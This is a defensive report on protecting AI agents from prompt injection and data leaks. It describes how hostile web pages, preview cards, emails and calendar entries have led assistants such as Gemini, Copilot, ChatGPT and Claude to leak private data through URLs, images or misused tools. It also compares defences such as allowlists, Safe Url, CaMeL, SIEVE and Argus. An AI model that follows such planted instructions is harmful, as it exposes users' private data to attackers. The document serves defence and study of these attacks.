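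Kleidermacher and Liderman consider this insufficient. They complain that continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen falls outside the certification scheme, and the European Commission's list of the five features confirms this. They also say that users could bypass certification and that outside bodies could approve apps without Google's oversight. The Commission, however, says that independent bodies will certify apps "along with Google".

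Google has an obvious commercial interest in keeping rivals out, but the security problem is real, and the best evidence for it comes from attacks on Google's own assistant, Gemini. Gemini had all the vetting Google could give it and still opened windows on a stranger's instructions, so restricting access to approved companies does not remove the danger. The attacks still give some support for restriction, because every additional assistant with the same access would need its own defences. Even with dedicated security teams, Google needed almost three months to deal with SafeBreach's report, and a small developer might take longer.

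User consent lets a phone's owner choose which company's assistant reads their messages, but gives them no control over who writes those messages. Certification could offer more protection if its standards included tests with hostile messages and invitations.

Google asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the decision in full or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google's stated grounds are weaker privacy safeguards and new security risks. The decision requires Google to publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, and to open most of the features to other assistants by 1 August 2027.

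## Limiting which addresses are fetched automatically

Slack's previews, Copilot's answers and ChatGPT's research agent all leaked private data when software requested an address that contained the data. Defenders can set a rule for which addresses may be requested. The rule runs in ordinary software outside the model, so it still applies when a hostile email has led the model to treat the request as part of its task.

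Microsoft (2025) calls a defence deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, and probabilistic if it only makes success less likely. Instructions to the model are probabilistic, as are classifiers that look for planted text. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences because they offer "hard guarantees", but knows of no deterministic way to detect prompt injection.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar view by comparing agents with customer service staff. A company can't ensure that nobody deceives its staff, so it limits the refunds they can give. OpenAI argues that the most effective attacks on agents now resemble the stories people use to deceive each other, so detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie. Its example is an email, apparently taken from Radware's ShadowLeak research, that worked in half of the tests.

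*Silent Egress* showed how unreliable a stricter prompt can be, and *The Framing Gap* (2026) later found that the prompt's exact wording matters a great deal. Telling a model not to disclose a secret "in any form" cut leaks from 31.9% to zero. When the instruction listed specific behaviours without that phrase, the rate was 48.8%. A separate detector caught every reworded attack in the experiment with no false alarms. But EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier, and a designer cannot know in advance which attacks a detector will miss.

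### Blocking outside images

The oldest of these controls limits which images a browser may load. In 2023 Rehberger showed that a comment or advertisement on a web page could make Microsoft's Bing Chat add to its answer an image whose address contained private text from the page. The browser requested the image immediately, without a click.

Microsoft fixed the flaw at least partly with a content security policy. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, the new policy allowed images from only four Bing domains. Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023 and heard on 15 June that Microsoft had fixed it, though he later dated the fix to May.

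Such a policy stops the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly, whatever the model writes. It also prevents the assistant from showing pictures from most of the web. The policy has no effect on requests that the browser doesn't make, such as Slack's previews or an agent's own web requests.

Attackers can also bypass the policy by exploiting a service it permits, as EchoLeak and SearchLeak showed. One of the four domains in the 2023 policy was Bing's main address, which SearchLeak used three years later.

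Google went further and stopped displaying any outside images in Gemini's answers. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* therefore describes EchoLeak's image leak as not applicable to Gemini. For links, Google relies on Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites. This helps against known dangerous sites, but Safe Browsing may not have identified an attacker's new site yet.

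OpenAI at first declined to fix the image flaw in ChatGPT, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, written when Anthropic fixed the same flaw in Claude. In December 2023, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's web page to check with an OpenAI server whether each image address was safe.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* described OpenAI's check on image addresses as a step in the right direction, but some images from outside domains still loaded and the iPhone app had no check. Willison (2023) called the solution "half-baked". OpenAI also did not publish its criteria, whereas anyone can read a browser policy and see which domains it permits.

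### Domain allowlists and redirects

A domain allowlist restricts an agent's tools to approved domains. In *Silent Egress*, an allowlist blocked every attempt to send the secret. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a tool that lets Claude read web pages, describes a setting for permitted domains, where each entry also covers its subdomains. Anthropic warns that letters from other alphabets can make a false domain look like a real one, and advises developers to use plain ASCII names and review their lists regularly.

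A strict list of allowed domains keeps a research agent off most of the web. It also doesn't check the rest of the address, so a request to a permitted domain can still carry private data. One Claude feature had a default setting that permitted only sites for downloading software packages, but Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* found that this setting still let data out.

Redirects can also get around an address check. A server can answer a request with a second address, which a browser or web tool usually then fetches automatically. If the software checks only the first address, a trusted site can forward the request to an untrusted one. The security company Tenable found this weakness in an earlier OpenAI check. The check always accepted links on Bing's domain, but Bing's search results use links on that domain that redirect to other websites.

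The remedy is to check every address in a redirect chain before requesting it. Refusing all redirects would be simpler, but it would break many ordinary links, including shortened links and links to pages that have moved. Even a thorough check covers only the redirects that the requesting software receives, so it would have missed the request that Bing's own servers made in SearchLeak.

### Proxies and stored copies

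A proxy is a server that makes web requests on behalf of other machines. An organisation that sends all its agents' requests through a proxy can enforce its allowlist, check redirects and record requests in one place. The proxy also hides users' IP addresses from the websites.

A proxy alone doesn't protect private data in an address, because it has to send the address to the site to get the page. Anthropic has agreed with some customers to keep none of their data after answering a request, but it warns them that the operator of a fetched site may still keep whatever the address contained.

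If the proxy instead returns only copies that it stored earlier, the attacker's site receives no request, even when the model tries to fetch an address that contains private data. The drawback is that pages may be missing or out of date.

### Asking the user

When Microsoft can't block a risky action with a fixed rule, it asks for the user's consent. Copilot in Outlook can draft a message, for example, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft admits that such steps make a product less convenient. In separate guidance for developers, Microsoft describes checking with the user before risky actions as the last line of defence.

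*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists three of Google's deterministic defences: asking the user for confirmation, sanitising web addresses, and limiting which tools an agent can use one after another. Google manages these rules centrally and can change them faster than it can retrain a model.

Software can ensure that users are asked for confirmation, but not that they answer sensibly. SafeBreach got past Gemini's confirmations because the user didn't understand what they were approving. A useful warning therefore has to show what data will be sent and where. OpenAI's warning about an unverified link displays the address and explains that it may include information from the conversation. This helps if the user can read the private data in the address, but an attacker may have disguised it.

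### OpenAI's check for public addresses

In January 2026 OpenAI explained how it now decides which addresses ChatGPT and its agents can open automatically, and also published a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. OpenAI checks whether the exact address was already public, rather than whether the website seems trustworthy. An address that was public independently of the user's conversation is much less likely to contain that user's private data.

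The method has four steps:

1. An independent crawler explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to fetch an address automatically, the software looks for exactly that address in the crawler's record.
3. If the record contains the address, the agent loads it.
4. If it doesn't, the software either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user, who must then choose whether to open the link.

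Suppose a user has connected their mailbox to an agent and asks it about a rail strike. The agent finds an article at `news.example/rail-strike` and opens it because the crawler has already recorded the address. But an attacker owns the site, and the article contains a hidden instruction to open the page again with a detail from the user's mail added to the address.

The misled agent requests `news.example/rail-strike?note=clinic-tuesday`. Many web servers ignore an unfamiliar note after the question mark and return the same article, but they still log the full address. The crawler has never recorded this version, so the agent can't load it automatically. An allowlist that included `news.example` would have accepted the address with or without the note.

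The check blocks any addition that makes the address new, so it doesn't have to identify "clinic-tuesday" as private. The word and randomness filters in *Silent Egress* relied on assumptions about what a secret looks like.

OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted domains. Links on a trusted site can redirect elsewhere, and a strict list would trigger so many warnings that people might learn to dismiss them without reading them.

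The second reason could also apply to OpenAI's own method. An article published a few minutes ago, or a page that only its owner can open, may be safe but missing from the record. Sending the agent to another source first avoids some warnings, but it doesn't help a user who needs that particular page. OpenAI gives no figure for how often its check stops harmless requests, so it is plausible but unproven that the check stops fewer of them than a domain list would.

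OpenAI says the check protects only against leaks through the address. It does not make a page's content trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. In the example, the hostile article passed the check and reached the model, where it could still have caused a false answer or a leak through another tool.

### Small leaks and uncovered products

Rehberger had reported the original image flaw to OpenAI almost three years earlier. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he called the new method "a significant improvement" but not a complete solution. A misled agent can still reveal small amounts of information by choosing which public addresses to open, as OpenAI also acknowledges in its paper.

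Rehberger suggests reducing this leak by storing each page for a few minutes or preventing an agent from requesting the same address twice in one session. Either measure would interfere little with most research tasks, though an agent that watches a page for changes needs to request it repeatedly. He had not recently tested whether OpenAI already did this.

ChatGPT reportedly treats an address as safe for the rest of a chat if the user typed it. This is convenient because people often paste links to new or obscure pages. A link the user chose is also unlikely to contain data that a hostile page told the agent to add. The exception is less safe if the user copied the link from a stranger's message.

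Rehberger's other concern is that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the check or use it in their products. The concern is reasonable, since OpenAI's 2023 check was missing from the iPhone app, and in 2025 Radware found no restriction on the addresses that Deep Research could open. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports a similar gap in Google's Gemini, whose protections for images and links did not cover its browsing tool. Until Google fixed it, the tool could send a user's saved information and location to an outsider.

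In March 2026, OpenAI said it had extended the check, which it calls Safe Url, to searches and page visits in Deep Research, and to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser. Programs that ChatGPT creates for users run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that detects unexpected outside connections and asks for consent.

Outside evidence about how well the check works is limited. *The Framing Gap* tested ChatGPT with attacks that had made the underlying model, used without the rest of the product, leak in up to 100% of trials. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials. If the trials were independent, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

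The paper does not attribute ChatGPT's better result to any particular defence, and Safe Url may not have been responsible. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of fail before Safe Url is needed, because the agent is trained to refuse them. If the agent refuses every attack in a test, the test shows little about how well Safe Url would work when the agent fails to refuse.

### Anthropic's rule about where an address came from

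Anthropic's web tool also blocks addresses the model has made up, but it doesn't need a record of the public web. Claude can fetch an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or a search result. Willison (2025) considers this rule the most protective part of the design, because common attacks tell the model to build an address from private data.

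The protection this rule offers depends on which sources of addresses it trusts. Willison pointed out that developers often paste outside text into what the system treats as the user's message, so the system can mistake a stranger's link for one the user provided. Anthropic also accepted addresses from the results of a developer's own tools, and those results might include a stranger's email. Anthropic's newer documentation describes a setting to refuse addresses that appear only in such results.

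The tool was also allowed to follow links inside the pages it fetched. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described how Ayush Paul had used a chain of such links to make Claude reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and stopped the tool from following these links. The change fixed the problem but made the tool less useful for research, which often involves following references from one page to another.

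The two companies' rules treat some common addresses differently:

| Address | OpenAI's check | Anthropic's rule after the July 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Typed by the user | Opens, as Rehberger understands it | Opens |
| Returned by a web search | Opens if the crawler has recorded it | Opens |
| Found only as a link on a fetched page | Opens if the crawler has recorded it | Refused |
| Known address with private data added by the model | Another source or a warning | Refused |

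Anthropic's approach is easier for a small developer to copy because it requires only a list of the addresses in a conversation and their sources, while OpenAI's requires a large, current index of the web. A developer who uses Anthropic's approach should record each address's source before combining outside text with the user's message, since the software may not be able to tell the two apart afterwards.

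Anthropic warns in its documentation that some risk remains, and advises developers who handle sensitive data to consider turning the tool off, restricting it to safe domains or limiting the number of requests. The tool refuses addresses longer than 250 characters, which limits how much data a single request can carry.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

For users with especially sensitive data, OpenAI offers a stricter setting called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. The owners of public addresses therefore can't learn anything from which ones the agent chooses to browse.

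According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode, and prevents ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers, and search results may be old or missing. OpenAI does not consider the setting necessary for most people. A user can turn it off for a single chat, which makes the setting less inconvenient but removes its restrictions from that chat.

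Lockdown Mode does not keep hostile text out of the context window, so an instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still produce a wrong answer. OpenAI also does not guarantee that no data will leak. The setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers have to restrict that access separately, with a domain allowlist and limits on the types of web request Codex can make. Allowing only requests that read pages would stop Codex from submitting a form, but each request would still send a full address to the website.

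In workplaces that manage their own ChatGPT accounts, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable connected apps. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against any action that changes something in another service unless the administrator is confident that an attacker cannot see the effect. For an app that posts to Slack, this means checking link previews as well as who is in the channel.

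## Keeping fetched text away from an agent's powers

Limits on outgoing requests still allow many attacks. A hostile page can pass OpenAI's check for public addresses and reach the model, where it may do harm without any outside request. The false invoice amount in Gibney's summaries did not have to leave the user's screen, and Gemini opened the windows with a command it was allowed to use.

OpenAI describes such attacks as combining a source and a sink. The source lets an attacker influence the agent, as a preview card can. The sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message. An attack needs both, so a designer can either teach the model to ignore hostile text or build the software so that such text cannot trigger the dangerous capability.

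### Defences that rely on a model's judgement

Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods. StruQ trains a model on examples that keep the instruction and the data in separate parts. SecAlign rewards the model for answers that ignore an injected instruction. Both methods change the model, so a company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic depends on the training its supplier has done.

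Delimiters can be added without access to the model. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, puts marks around outside text, spreads a mark throughout it, or encodes it, to signal its source to the model. Delimiters alone had no visible effect in *Silent Egress*, and later tests had similar results. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 126 attack scenarios five times each against OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They scored strictly, counting a single success in five runs as a breach. The attack succeeded in 97.3% of scenarios, with or without delimiters. Telling the model to ignore instructions in tool results lowered the rate only to 96.4%.

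A classifier is a separate program that reads incoming text and withholds whatever looks like an attack. In the same test, a classifier called DataSentinel increased the share of failed attacks from 2.7% to 22.2%, but it raised false alarms in 20.9% of harmless runs.

Missing text can stop an agent from doing its job. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested another classifier on AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 simulated tasks with planted attacks. The classifier cut the attack success rate from 12.0% to 2.3%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 89.7% to 53.6%.

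Attackers can also adapt to defences. Kashyap and colleagues cite work by Hackett and colleagues in which disguised spelling got past commercial detectors in up to 100% of cases. The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. A defence that stops a fixed list of old attacks may therefore do little against an attacker who can study it and try again.

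### How resistant current models are

Newer models follow planted instructions much less often. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), the model did about as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. But Anthropic also says the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

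Cheaper models matter at least as much here, because developers use them for quick, repetitive work such as summarising notifications. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that one of these models, Claude Haiku 5.5, has improved too.

Success rates for three Anthropic models from earlier in 2026 give designers a rough idea of how often attacks get through, which a comparison with a previous model does not. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's February system card, and Digital Applied (2026) took the Fable 5 figure from the June card. The Mythos Preview figures come from *Section 8*, a set of notes on that model's card.

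| Model | Type of test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 0.43% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | An outside benchmark from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute | 1 | 0.1% |
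| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

A model that is safe in one setting can be vulnerable in another, as Opus 4.6 was. None of these tests used chat previews, so the figures are only a rough guide to how a channel assistant would behave.

The meaning of an attack success rate depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeed, 200 attempts would produce an average of 0.82 successes per scenario. If an attacker breaches 0.41% of scenarios within 200 attempts, the model is far safer. A buyer should ask which measure a supplier is using.

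Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 9 November 2026), which may do better. But no leading developer seems to have reduced the attack success rate to zero. Attacks in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on long office tasks, have succeeded against frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and gains from finding failures, but a single working attack is enough to show that the rate isn't zero.

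### What a small rate adds up to

Suppose each hostile text succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n hostile texts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per hostile text | After 100 texts | After 1,000 texts | After 5,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.3% |
| 0.43% | 35.0% | 98.7% | Over 99.9% |

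Only hostile texts count towards n, and most previews and emails are harmless. If a company's agents automatically read 5,000 cards, emails and alerts a day and one in a thousand was hostile, they would read five hostile texts a day, or 1,825 a year. If 0.1% of those succeed, the company should expect about two successful attacks a year, and if 0.43% succeed, it should expect about eight.

The formula tends to overstate the chance of at least one breach because real attempts are not independent. If they were, an attacker who succeeds 17.8% of the time on the first attempt would have more than a 78.6% chance of at least one success by the eighth. Against Opus 4.6, reaching 78.6% took 200 attempts. Evidently, almost every attack failed in some test scenarios, while attacks in others succeeded quickly.

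The expected number of successes is n × p even if the attacks aren't independent, as long as p is the correct average probability of success. If some workflows are weaker than others, the company's eight breaches might all occur in one badly designed workflow. The largest uncertainty is p, since real attacks may be cruder or cleverer than those in the laboratory.

### Separating the reader from the planner

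Two breaches a year may be acceptable if the worst result is a badly sorted link, but not if the agent can pay invoices. For such agents, some researchers prefer to make the harmful action impossible even when hostile text has fully misled the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with serious consequences.

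One of their patterns uses two models, an idea that Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose a channel assistant has to sort the week's links into a reading list, and the description on one preview card contains an instruction to copy private messages into a public channel. With two models, the work goes as follows:

1. Ordinary software fetches the card and stores its title and description under a name such as `card_17`.
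2. A reader model receives the card's text and a fixed question about it. The reader has no tools and no access to private messages.
3. The reader fills in fixed fields, such as a topic from a list of eight and a publication date.
4. Ordinary software checks the fields and rejects anything other than a listed topic or a valid date.
5. A planner model, which does have tools, receives the user's request, the checked fields and the name `card_17`. It never sees the card's words.
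6. The planner places `card_17` in the reading list, and ordinary software inserts the stored title when it shows the list to the user.

Even if the instruction on the card takes over the reader completely, the worst the reader can do is give a wrong topic or date. A choice among eight topics carries three bits, which is far too little to pass an instruction to the planner.

The protection depends on keeping the fields that narrow. If a developer added a field for a one-sentence summary, the reader could copy the hostile instruction into it, and the planner would then read it. A summary is safe for the planner only if the software treats it like the title, storing it and showing it to the user but keeping it out of the planner's context window.

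The user still sees a title that a stranger wrote and may believe it. The software should also display the title as plain text, so that it can't load an image or produce another preview.

The separation also does not ensure that the extracted values are correct. If the reader takes an account number from an invoice, an attacker's number passes the same format check as a genuine one. The planner may then make the kind of payment the user asked for, but to the wrong account.

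In plan-then-execute, another pattern in the paper, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. A hostile email can't add a call, but it can still influence what the agent writes in a reply it had already planned. In the strictest pattern, the model only chooses from a preset list of actions and never sees their results.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that each pattern makes an agent less flexible. They think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and they advise developers to build agents for particular jobs.

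### CaMeL and the price of a guarantee

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that also protects the values passed between the two models. Its planner turns the user's request into a program before reading any outside text. An interpreter runs the program and calls a reader without tools when it needs a value from free text. The interpreter records where every value came from and who may see it, and checks those records against a policy before each tool call.

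Suppose a user asks an agent to send Priya a venue's address from a link preview. The program fetches the card, has the reader extract the address, and sends it to Priya using her details in the user's contacts. A hostile card can supply a false address for the venue, but it can't add a recipient or a step. If the program had to take the recipient from the card too, the policy could block the message or require the user's approval.

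On AgentDojo, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in force, while an undefended agent solved 84%. That seven-point drop is modest for an agent that handles sensitive data.

Kashyap and colleagues got less favourable results when they tested CaMeL with GPT-5.1. It stopped 54.8% of the attacks and completed 77.0% of the tasks, compared with 98.4% for the undefended agent. They were comparing CaMeL with their own system. Their agent ran shell commands, whereas CaMeL is designed for tools with clear inputs and outputs. In 15 of their 126 scenarios, the hostile instruction was in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design. The 54.8% therefore doesn't refute CaMeL's guarantee, but it shows how much protection a developer can lose by applying the design to an agent it doesn't suit.

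CaMeL also requires a developer to replace the software that runs the agent's tools. The reading-list design above is much easier to build because it needs only one extra model call and a format check.

### Labels that follow the text

CaMeL's records are a form of taint tracking, a much older security technique. Software labels incoming data and copies the label to everything the data influences. Before an action uses labelled data, the software applies a rule to determine whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user.

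The text an agent reads needs labels for both trust and privacy. For example, a preview card is untrusted but public, while a direct message is trusted but private. If a model reads both and writes a reply, the reply takes the stricter label of each kind, so it is untrusted and private. A rule can then forbid the agent to post that reply in a public channel, whatever it contains. The rule is deterministic in Microsoft's sense because it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

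Microsoft researchers applied this method, called information-flow control, in a system called FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). FIDES can store an untrusted tool result in a variable, which the planner passes to another tool without reading the contents. If the planner needs information from the contents, an isolated model can answer a narrow question about them. In tests on AgentDojo, FIDES completed a broad range of tasks while enforcing its security rules.

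The variables are there because labels spread. In an ordinary program, each output uses particular inputs, so software can often tell which outputs to label. But a language model produces each word from everything in its context window, so once a channel assistant has read one stranger's preview card, every later reply and tool call has to carry the untrusted label, even if the card had no effect on it.

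In a busy channel this would happen within minutes. The agent would then have to stop or ask for confirmation before nearly every useful action, and users would soon stop reading the requests. Variables and separate readers delay the problem by keeping outside text out of the planner's context window, but they don't help if the planner has to read that text to decide what to do next.

Labels for private data spread in the same way. Kashyap and colleagues' system, Argus, labels any process that opens a sensitive file. The file's contents reach the agent as tool output, so the agent and every command it starts afterwards carry the label for the rest of the session. To keep the agent usable, Argus lets labelled processes send data to destinations the user's request has authorised. It uses a language model to judge the other destinations, although taint tracking was supposed to make relying on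 a model's judgement unnecessary.

### Checking only the doubtful actions

Some builders find strict isolation impractical, and tests of IPIGuard support them. IPIGuard makes an agent follow a plan of tool calls drawn up in advance. Liang and colleagues tested it on AgentLure, a benchmark where the agent often has to work out the right action from what it reads. Attacks rarely succeeded, but the agent completed only 42.5% of its tasks even without an attack, so a company would probably switch such a defence off.

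Liang and colleagues propose a compromise called SIEVE. Before the agent starts, a model turns the user's request into a graph of expected tool calls, with a rule for where each value should come from. A value may be fixed by the request, such as an amount of $50, or tied to a particular field in an earlier result. If a proposed action matches the graph and every value matches its rule, ordinary code lets it through. Otherwise SIEVE gives the action a score between 0 and 1:

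score = 0.7 × need + 0.1 × relevance + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

SIEVE scores each action the agent proposes. For one part of the score, a language model judges how necessary the action is to the user's task. The other parts measure how closely the agent's stated reason resembles the request, how reliable the source is, and how much damage the tool could do. SIEVE approves an action that scores 0.8 or more, blocks one that scores 0.5 or less, and asks the user about anything in between.

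| Defence on AgentLure | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 100% | 47.5% |
| IPIGuard | 2.8% | 42.5% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT, which adjusts its rules as the agent works | 6.6% | 82.5% | 40.9% |
| SIEVE | 5.9% | 97.5% | 43.8% |

SIEVE keeps nearly all of the agent's usefulness when there is no attack. During attacks, the agent finishes slightly fewer tasks than it would with no defence, so blocking an attack does not ensure that the user's task gets done. Sending only doubtful actions to the second stage cut the number of second-stage reviews from 3.60 to 2.05 per task, which saved money and time with no loss in completed tasks.

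SIEVE's weights make it vulnerable to hostile text that gets the judging model to give full marks for need. The score is then at least 0.7, so SIEVE can no longer block the action outright, and the other three parts decide only whether it asks the user. Researchers distrust this kind of dependence on judgement because adaptive attacks have beaten so many filters.

Liang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack in which a model given SIEVE's scoring policy rewrote each planted instruction once. The success rate rose from 5.9% to 7.5%. That small increase is encouraging, but a single rewrite is a mild test because an attacker with hundreds of attempts could learn from each failure.

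All 19 attacks that beat SIEVE in the main test succeeded because the user had told the agent to do whatever an outside document or message required, and the attacker had entirely replaced the genuine instructions. In one case, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event, which the attacker had replaced with an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider. SIEVE could not detect the replacement, and perhaps the user could not either. Better reasoning about the text would not have helped, because the text did not show who had written it. A system that verified the author could have provided that information.

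### Enforcement in the operating system

Argus puts its checks below the agent, in the Linux kernel. A coding agent must go through the kernel to open a file, start a program or contact a server, even when it is following instructions from a hostile page. Argus pauses risky requests, such as sending data or changing files outside the project folder, until it finds permission for them.

Argus bases permission on what the user typed and on a list of approved resources set by an administrator. Text that the agent has read can never grant permission. If neither source clearly covers a request, a small language model compares it with the user's task. When Argus refuses a command, it stops only that command, and the agent can look for another way to finish the job. After ten refusals, Argus ends the session.

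| Model | Successful attacks without Argus | Successful attacks with Argus | Harmless runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |

Argus hardly reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, and no attack switched it off. With GPT-5.1, Argus stopped 61.1% of attacks and CaMeL stopped 54.8%, a difference of eight scenarios out of 126 that could be due to chance. The difference in completed tasks was much clearer, at 98.2% with Argus and 77.0% with CaMeL.

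The choice of model mattered more than the defence. Opus 4.7 with no extra protection let through fewer attacks than any of the other three models did with Argus.

Argus also did worse than its averages suggest on attacks relevant to enrichment. It did best when an attack ran unusual commands or stole credentials. But when the hostile text was in a web page, a file or search results, attacks on the three weaker models failed in only 20% to 46.7% of scenarios, because the resulting requests looked like normal work.

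A channel assistant would be harder still to protect this way, because its useful and harmful replies both reach the operating system as data sent to Slack, which the assistant must be able to contact. Kashyap and colleagues say Argus's guarantees don't cover attacks that use only authorised operations. Customers also can't install such a system on an assistant that runs on its provider's servers, as Copilot and ChatGPT do. For these agents, the separation has to happen earlier, in the software that decides which model reads the card.

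## Which enrichment steps to disable, isolate or keep

The software that gathers text for an agent can disable an enrichment step, isolate it or keep it with limits. Disabling the step prevents the content it would add from reaching the model. Isolating it means that a separate model without tools reads the content and passes on only checked values. Keeping it with limits lets the agent read the content, but ordinary software restricts what the agent can do afterwards.

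An assistant might help an office manager, Dana, track deliveries. It reads a Slack channel that Dana's company shares with a supplier, searches Dana's mailbox and posts replies in the channel. In the simplest version, one model does all of this, with the channel's messages and any matching emails in the same context window.

### Four questions about each step

The choice depends on four questions:

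1. Can a stranger write this text?
2. Does the task need it?
3. What private data is in reach?
4. What can the agent do or send after reading it?

A designer needs a list of everything that enters the context window to find out where strangers can write. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), a guide from a company that teaches security testing, suggests listing the system prompt, user input, retrieved documents, tool responses, memory and conversation history. Anything an outsider can write to is a possible route for prompt injection. That includes memory, which is easy to forget. SafeBreach planted a false fact in Gemini's memory.

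A message may arrive with text its sender didn't write, such as the text in a preview card. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can often edit a wiki or leave a comment on an approved site, so a list of approved domains doesn't guarantee that this text is safe.

Dana's assistant needs the channel's messages and the supplier's emails. It hardly ever needs the cards, since a linked page's description rarely shows when a delivery will arrive. Removing text that the task doesn't need is the easiest protection to apply, and it doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack.

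The agent can reach private data already in its context window and any it can look up after reading hostile text, such as the file of keys in Rehberger's test of the Slack connector. Dana's assistant can search the whole mailbox, so it can reach salary letters and login codes even when the question is about pallets.

An agent's credentials are a poor guide to what it should be able to do. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. Dana's assistant might be able to post in twenty channels when she wants it to reply in only one.

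It may also reach beyond Slack. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) counts loading an image, or even offering the user a link to click, as a way to send data out. By that standard, an assistant that can put any link in a reply can send data to any web server.

In the simple version of the assistant, the answers about private data and actions are the same for every step, because all the text ends up in one context window. A preview card therefore has the same data and tools within its reach as an email does. The designer can then decide as follows:

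- If the task doesn't need the text, disable the step.
- If the task needs text that strangers can write, but can do without either private data or the power to act and send, keep the step and remove whichever the task can do without.
- If the task needs all of these together, isolate the text.

Any restriction has to last as long as hostile text could remain in the context window, because the harmful action may come later, as it did in the calendar attacks on Gemini.

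### A decision for each step

| Step | Decision | Reason | Cost to users | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previews on messages the agent posts | Disable | The chat app sends out any data in the link before anyone clicks | Links appear without a card | Documented flaw |
| Previews on messages the agent reads | Disable, or isolate if the task is about the links | A website's owner writes the card, and few tasks need it | The agent knows less about linked pages | Laboratory result |
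| Images in the agent's replies | Disable wherever the model wrote the address | The browser loads them automatically, and a permitted site may pass the data on | No pictures from the web | Documented flaw |
| Retrieval from mail and shared channels | Isolate | Outsiders' text arrives beside private messages | Slower answers, and fewer open-ended ones | Documented flaw |
| Reading notifications and calendar entries | Keep with limits: only on request, and with no power to act or send for the rest of the conversation | Anyone who can contact the user can write them | The user needs a new conversation to control a device or send a message | Documented flaw |
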